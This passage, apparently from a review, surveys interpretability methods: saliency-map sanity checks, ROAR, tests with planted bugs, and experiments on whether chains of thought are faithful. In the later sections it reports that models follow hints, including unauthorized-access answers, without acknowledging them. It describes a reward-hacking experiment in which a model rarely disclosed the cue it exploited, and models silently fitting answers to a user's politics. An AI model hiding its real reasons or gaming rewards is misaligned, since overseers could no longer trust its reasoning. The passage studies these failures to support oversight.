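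The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. After several rounds of scrambling, a person could still make out the bird from the photograph. But many scores had switched between positive and negative, and when the researchers took the sign into account, the correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately.

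Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a map may stay the same because of the pictures used, even if the method does depend on the model. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one will look alike. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one, so it passed the sanity check. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method which ignores the model is useless for debugging, but they argue that the original pictures could not be used to identify such methods.

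Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the measurement itself. Pure noise does extremely well on the weight test because two noisy maps never resemble each other, and this favors gradient maps, which are noisy. Scrambling the later layers also leaves the earlier ones intact, so even faithful maps can look similar before and after. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the later layers compute, and a faithful map should leave it dark both times.

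*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and again found that the methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to scrambling. The critics question what can be inferred from such results. A method may fail because of the choice of pictures, and a pass means very little, since noise passes too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling a new image model changed its heat maps a great deal, and still infers from this that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

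### Deleting what the map highlights

Binder and colleagues were puzzled that guided backpropagation does so badly on the weight test but clearly beats the gradient on a *removal test*. In a removal test, the researcher deletes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the model's performance falls. If the scores are right, performance should fall steeply.

However, researchers can't delete a pixel from a photograph. They have to paint over it, and no photograph in the training data was covered in thousands of grey specks. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this mismatch affects accuracy. The researchers' network classified 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they painted over 90% of the pixels at random. A new network, trained from scratch on photographs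 with the same damage, reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike anything in its training.

Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes a heat map for every training and test picture, paints over the highest-scoring 10%, 30% or more of the pixels, trains new networks on the damaged pictures, and measures their accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the deleted pixels held little that the rest of the picture lacked. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods this way on three large sets of photographs, training five networks for each combination. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many gradients by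 averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random choice.

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the retrained network is not the one under investigation. In the segregated city, postcode and ethnic group always go together. If a bank's model uses only the postcode, a faithful method gives the postcode the top score. But a model retrained without the postcode can use the ethnic group instead, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful method scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that duplicate information can delay the fall in accuracy, and recommended deleting features in stages until no copy remains.

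Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so much of the information is duplicated. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed how strongly this affects ROAR results. They deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs without consulting any model. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. They then blurred the heat maps of existing methods, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a later variant called ROAD.

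The gradient may thus have done poorly partly because its maps are speckled. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also hints at this. In its ROAR experiment, integrated gradients again did badly, with no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. The best methods had smooth maps, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed.

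### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the usual analysis, which found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on AI models has the same weakness, even with newer methods. Researchers have used three kinds of method to obtain plausible findings from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into many components that people can often label with a concept. Other methods look for a *circuit*, a small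 set of internal parts that supposedly carries out a task.

Their basic remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks known to lack the mechanism. Suppose an analysis gives some score for the real network, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher repeats it on B randomized networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that a network without the mechanism would rarely do so well. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

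Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 randomized copies. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance at every layer. Yet at no layer could the test distinguish the trained model from the randomized copies, although the gap between them tended to grow in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the test could distinguish them only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word and survives passing through random layers. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects both what the model computed and what the text supplied, and only the excess over random networks is evidence of computation. Yona and Greenfeld's work with handwritten digits raised the same problem, and measuring the excess addresses it better than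 a simple pass or fail.

Comparison with random networks is an easy test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and an explanation that passes it may still be only one of several that fit the data equally well. Suppose a loan model has two internal parts, A and B. Both switch on for a bad postcode, and the model refuses the applicant if either is on. One analyst disables B, finds that the model still makes the same decisions, and reports that A is the mechanism. Another disables A, finds the same, and reports that B is the mechanism. Both reports fit the data, neither is simpler, and more data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Forcing each part on separately for an applicant with a good postcode shows that both reports are wrong. The model refuses her when A is forced on, which contradicts the report that only B matters, and forcing B on refutes the report about A in the same way.

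Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error, and how much the result varies with the data and the random starting point. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. They should also compare the finding with explicit alternatives. These can be subtler than a fully random network, such as a network with a single block reset, a network whose training stopped halfway, or the real network with shuffled labels. Many of these comparisons take little compute even for large models.

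Méloux and colleagues argue that better methods will not make these precautions unnecessary, because most improvements so far have been statistical precautions of this kind that researchers added to one method at a time. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that a researcher can still choose the questions so that her favourite explanation wins, as long as she discloses the choice. They exempt exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses, and much debugging is exploratory in this sense.

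### Four kinds of bug

Random weights are an extreme fault that any developer would notice from the network's answers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also tested attribution methods on more realistic bugs. They compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

To plant one bug, a misleading background, the researchers pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had learned the shortcut. All 15 explanation methods gave weight to the background. Their maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map, but the researchers had built that reference partly from each method's own map of the empty background. Against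 a stricter reference, which marked all of the background and none of the animal, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best under ROAR, scored below 0.1.

For a second bug, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. Heat maps gave little help, because the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network trained on that picture with its correct label (similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99). They also repeated the weight test, as a stand-in for a programming error that resets part of a network. The maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods again did not reflect changes in the later layers. Finally, they gave networks kinds of pictures that were not in their training data, such as clothes for a network trained on digits. Some heat maps looked so much like those from a network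 trained on clothes that a developer inspecting them by eye could have missed the problem, although the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. The heat maps seem to have contributed little to the lowest rating, because testers who rejected the mislabelled model overwhelmingly cited its wrong answers instead. Most testers noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

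### Faults nobody suspects

In these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In the faulty versions, the training pictures of one class carried a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). The team called a network faulty only if adding the cue to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and sound only if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

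When the tag was in the picture, the heat maps of faulty networks highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the heat maps of sound networks also highlighted the tag, even though those networks ignored it. On the dog pictures, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

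When the developer's pictures contain no tag, no map can highlight one. The maps of faulty and sound networks still differed somewhat on such pictures, and for the hand X-rays the similarity between their gradient maps was only 0.37. Such a difference could in principle alert the developer to a fault, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. In practice, however, the developer has one suspect network and no sound version of it for comparison, and a difference between maps would not identify the fault.

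The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "hospital tag". It found the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them. *Training point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced an answer, and it too required the user to start from a picture with the cue. In a study with 200 people, the researchers told half the groups about possible cues and left the others uninformed. The participants rated dog-breed models on the same 1 to 5 scale, with these medians:

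| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who both knew about the cues and had concept scores rejected the faulty model. Heat maps lowered its rating by a point, but a difference of that size means little here, because people who knew about the cues and had no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher than the sound one.

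Planted faults are also easier to find than most natural ones. Researchers make the cue strong, tie it to one class and test on pictures that contain it, so that they can be certain the network relies on it. A natural fault might be a bank's model giving a little weight to the postcode for some applicants, in combination with income, and the analyst would not know which applicants' files to check. Nearly all of these experiments also used images. Sun reports that researchers have since adapted attribution methods to language models that write long answers, where a fault may not be confined to a small region. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with shortcuts planted in text, in which a method's success depended on the task and the shortcut.

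The horse tag is the best evidence on the other side, since nobody suspected it. But it resembled a planted fault, because it was a visible mark in one corner of many pictures of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed a less obvious fault in their neural network even after inspecting heat maps by hand for all 20 object classes. The network recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the team's software had added at the borders to make the pictures square. The team found this only when a program sorted the heat maps into groups with similar patterns, and the aeroplane maps fell into unusually distinct groups. Changing the padding changed the network's output considerably.

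A heat map is most useful in debugging when it gives a developer a suspicion she can test by cutting out the tag or changing the padding. One that shows nothing suspicious is much less useful, because the fault may lie in something that her test pictures do not contain or that she would not recognize as a fault.

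## Experiments that change the question and check the stated reasons

Researchers can give a language model a known cause of error without retraining it. Adding a sentence to the question is often enough to change the answer, and they can then check whether the chain of thought mentions that sentence. Unlike a heat map, which can only highlight part of the input, a chain of thought can state the cause explicitly.

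### Counting acknowledgements

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They then ask each question again in a fresh conversation, adding a hint that points to an option the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions. The researchers read those 30 chains of thought, or have another language model (a *judge*) read them, and find nine that cite the hint as a reason. The *acknowledgement rate* is 9/30, or 30%. In the other 21, the hint appears to be an unverbalized factor. The rate excludes questions on which the model kept its answer, because the model doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect.

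Some of the 30 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. The unhinted options give an estimate of how many. Each question has two options that are neither the model's first answer nor the hinted one. If the model switched to one of these on six questions, that makes three chance switches per option, so about three of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. The hint caused the other 27, and the corrected rate is 9/27, or 33%. In general, with n options, s switches to the hinted option, r switches to other options and a acknowledgements,

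corrected rate = a / (s − r / (n − 2))

The correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options, which is false when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try without using the hint. The correction then removes too few chance switches, and the model looks less faithful than it is.

### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

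Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the solved examples that opened the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models picked up the pattern but systematically left it out of their chains of thought. When a cue like this pointed to wrong answers, the models often wrote arguments for those answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

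These models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Later *reasoning models* learn in training to write a long chain of thought before answering, which might make the text a better record of their actual reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 on Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in the grading code, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

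On average across these hints, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where Claude had used it, and R1's in 39%. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorized access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Rates were also lower on harder questions, with the rate on graduate-level science questions 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1, in relative terms, than on a broad set of exam questions.

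The team had noticed that the models seldom needed the unfaithful reasoning to reach their answers. They guessed that practice on problems that do require reasoning would lead a model to put more of its actual reasons into the text. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, here correct answers. The rate of acknowledgement at first rose by a relative 63% on the exam questions and 41% on the science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

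Another experiment studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of questions, but in most test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a medical question about what increases cancer risk includes a hint pointing to fish, and the model argues at length that fish is the answer without mentioning the hint.

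This is the most worrying result, since a developer reading the reasoning would have found an argument for a wrong answer but no sign of cheating. It is also the most artificial, because the training rewarded the hinted answer however the model argued for it. The team acknowledged that all their tests used multiple-choice questions that a model could answer without a chain of thought. The real reason may be harder to leave out on tasks where the model has to work through the steps in writing.

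### Newer models and less obvious hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was almost unrelated to model size.

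R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen's team found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek's model may have changed since then, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition alone can make a large difference. Young scored the answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, counted as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged only the answers without one.

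| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases first, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second from the bottom by one method and first by the other. Evidently, Claude judged that many chains of thought mentioned the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. So R1's higher score does not show that it became more faithful. Comparisons between models are safer within one study than across two.

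Young also searched for such phrases separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer shown to the user. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the data don't establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

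In all these tests the hint was part of the question. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, may instead be influenced by something it reads in an email or a file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives information about the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It can be a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer the user's preference.

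Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought only if it stated a decision to fit the answer to the preference. This is stricter than requiring a mention, since a model can mention the user's politics once and then argue for that side throughout. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool with identical wording. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference. The 11 models that took a separate reading test all identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, so the cues were not simply too obscure.

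The researchers also calculated how often a model silently follows a preference, as a share of all answers:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those acknowledge it, 30% of all answers follow it without acknowledging it. For someone overseeing an agent, this 30% figure is more useful than the acknowledgement rate, which can be very low even for a cue that rarely affects the answer. But it is harder to establish that an answer followed the preference because of the cue. The cues favoured each side equally often, so a model that took sides while ignoring them would still match about half of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only scenarios in which the model had taken no firm position without a cue.

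### Contradictory answers without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to plain questions, because models might leave out their reasons only when researchers set traps for them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. They collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 leading models and one model without the usual final training.

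They called a pair unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it might answer yes ten times out of ten to one question and five times out of ten to its reverse.
- Across all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with more mistakes was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

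In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no, as it did in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of one another. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but no single rule could produce both.

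GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%. R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04% (two pairs) with a short chain of thought. Claude's rate rose slightly with a much longer chain of thought, because it sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no to questions it had declined to answer with the short one.

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean towards yes or no for a type of question and then write reasoning to fit. They acknowledge that reversing a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and that the model might then reason faithfully from those facts. Models often gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question, which fits either explanation. A probe could partly detect the lean in a model's activations before the reasoning began, which is better evidence for the first explanation, though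 the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

Claude's 0.04% and its 25% acknowledgement rate measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Claude is far more faithful on ordinary questions. Chen's team counted only cases where a known cause had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which no lean had a noticeable effect. Suppose a hidden lean towards yes produces contradictory answers to 10 pairs in 1,000, and the model never mentions it. The rate of unfaithful pairs is then 1%, but the acknowledgement rate for the lean is zero. The pair test also misses any hidden reason that a model applies consistently. For example, a model that ranked films by title length would give compatible answers, whatever reasons it stated.

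### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that hint tests depend on a weakness that better models will lose. In 2025 Anthropic said it had no workable test of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Openly available models can still be tested this way, since Young's hints changed between 20% and 45% of their answers, depending on the model. But a test that doesn't depend on this weakness would still be useful. The observer test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

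The observer, in this case another language model, might see whether a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient and then predict its diagnosis of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 30%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the observer less accurate.

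The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two respects. The gain, averaged over five observers, ranged from 11% to 37% across the models.

Much of this gain does not depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Outsiders' explanations therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain, much as outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's work could guess what the participants would say. The models' own explanations kept a small advantage in all five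 model families, which suggests that the models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

The failures are also substantial. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups of pedestrians. The average gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, but the actual gain was 36%.

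An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while naming the wrong cause. A bank's model might use postcodes but attribute its refusals to local default rates. If the two are closely correlated in the records, an observer who believes the explanation will still predict the model's decisions very well. Using real records keeps the questions natural, but such records contain few cases where one of two correlated features changes without the other.

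One way to separate competing explanations for a model's answer is to edit the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for surprising answers to real users' prompts, makes 5 to 15 edits to each prompt, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 about a short program. In 26 of 30 runs, the model answered that a function called with the values 10 and 2 would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 runs. This result fits the explanation that the misleading names caused the mistake, but not the explanation that the model was bad at arithmetic.

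Karvonen and colleagues then asked an observer to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. The observer predicted no better with any of three tools for reading the model's activations than from the conversation alone, although these tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a warning about hint tests from earlier work by Hase and Potts, who trained models to explain themselves better. That training improved results by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on more general questions. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts, the improvement carried over to hints, which were not part of the training.

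### Changing the picture

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested models that accept images as well as text. They asked the models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and put cues either in the text, such as asterisks around one option, or in the photograph, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason cited the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. The models trained to reason still cited visual cues less often than textual ones.

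The reinforcement-trained models were also more likely to cite a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. Young describes an earlier experiment where the difference was even larger, with R1 acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints to logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model can often give a sound argument for a right answer without mentioning the hint. This may be another reason R1's scores differed, since Young's hints were always wrong and some of Chen's were right.

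Balasubramanian and colleagues noticed that some chains of thought showed a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. The researchers suggest treating such a sudden reversal as a warning sign, which an overseer could look for without knowing the cue.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports tests that remove an object from the picture instead of adding a cue. The researchers built about 5,300 test cases from some 3,400 pictures. Each case paired a picture with a copy from which an image editor had erased one object, such as a backpack. Eight models answered a question about both versions, and a judge checked whether their explanations mentioned the object. The simplest score counts a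 failure only when the answer changes and no explanation mentions the object:

score = 1 − (cases with a changed answer and no mention) / (all cases)

This is a poor measure because most answers don't change. If removing the object changes the answer in 10 of 100 cases, the score is at least 90% even if no explanation ever mentions it. The actual averages were between 90% and 95%.

A better score uses the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The shift caused by the edit is half the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities, so a move from 70% yes and 30% no to 40% yes and 60% no is a shift of 0.3. The researchers then correlated the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the object. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlation averaged 0.30 on one set of pictures and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first, it averaged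 0.20 and 0.13. The correlation was higher for all eight models on both sets when they explained afterwards.

This is surprising, since reasoning that comes before the answer can at least influence it. Part of the difference may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw the picture in 500 cases without removing anything, and tested one model on the results. When the model reasoned first, 8.0% of its answers changed, compared with 13.8% when an object was missing. When it answered first, 3.6% changed, compared with 9.4%. So more than half of the changes when the model reasoned first might have occurred without any removal, and changes unrelated to the object weaken the correlation. Even the higher correlations are weak, though, and the explanations often omitted an object that had mattered a great deal.

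### What silence can mean

Suppose a model switches to the professor's answer and never mentions the professor. This could be omission, where the model's activations contained the information that the hint mattered but the model left it out, as people often do when they write up an argument. It could be ignorance, where the hint changed the answer in a way the model had no means of reporting. Or it could be concealment, where training taught the model to keep such influences out of its reasoning because mentioning them had lowered its reward. The acknowledgement rate is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Asking for more detail might fix omission but can't fix ignorance, and a model that conceals its reasons may respond with a false answer.

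Some of the experiments narrow the possible explanations for these omissions. When GPT-OSS-120B mentions a hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, it cannot have left the hint out because it was unaware of it. Gema and colleagues instructed their models to attribute relevant information to its source. This reduced the difference between user messages and tool results in only seven of 15 models, sometimes because the models silently followed user messages more often. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points. A model that was hiding information from a monitor might have reacted more strongly, but one that had learned to leave it out everywhere might not react at all.

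A model may also seem not to mention a hint because the company that runs it shares only a summary of its reasoning, and the summary leaves the hint out. OpenAI gave Balasubramanian and colleagues only a summary of its o4-mini model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop hesitations and corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

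Mentioning a hint does not prove that the reasoning is faithful. Li and colleagues also require evidence that the model's activations represent what a reasoning step states and that this representation helps produce the answer. In a small experiment with hints from authorities, a language model given the reasoning and the answers correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the result does not show that the reasoning text helped. Seven analyses of the tested model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. Asking the question with and without the hint showed that the hint affected the answer, but not whether the written reasoning helped produce it.

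## Experiments that change the written reasoning itself

Hint tests do not show whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer. When a chain of thought works through a sum and ends with the right total, the model may have computed the total from the written steps, or it may have had the total already and written steps to match. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that the text is the same either way, so reading it cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers therefore edit the text, give it back to the model as though the model had written it, and ask for the answer again.

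### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the text

The basic edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The model tested was an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters, which newer systems have since surpassed. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

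The researchers cut off each piece of written reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences had no effect on that answer.

The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population owned at least one television, 24% of those owned at least four, and the model had to find the share of the whole population that owned at least four. It had correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. A second model then changed the 24% to 20% in that reasoning, and the first model continued from the altered step. It wrote that the result was 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so the mistake led it to a wrong answer.

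The researchers made two further edits to test why writing out the reasoning helps. The first tested whether the text carries information in a code that people can't read, for instance in its choice of words. They had another model reword the beginning of each text without seeing the question, which should destroy such a code, and accuracy barely changed. The second tested whether the model simply benefits from more computing time before it answers. They replaced the text with rows of dots, which give the same extra time, and accuracy did not rise.

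For cuts and mistakes, the researchers plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the text was intact. The score is the area above that curve. If a model gives its final answer 40% of the time with no text, then 50%, 70% and 90% as it sees each further quarter, and 100% with all of it, the score is 0.30. A score of zero means that the text made no difference. These are the results for six of the eight collections:

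| Questions | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| School science, harder | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

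The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions. It can also change answers without improving them. On the logic problems, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on the passages it lowered accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model's answer changes when it writes out its reasoning first. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion on seven of the eight question sets. To control the difficulty, they also gave the models addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning, and all models depended on it less for easier problems. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might choose a less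 capable model. That advice assumes that a model that ignores its written reasoning is being unfaithful, which may not be the case.

### When the model knows better than its text

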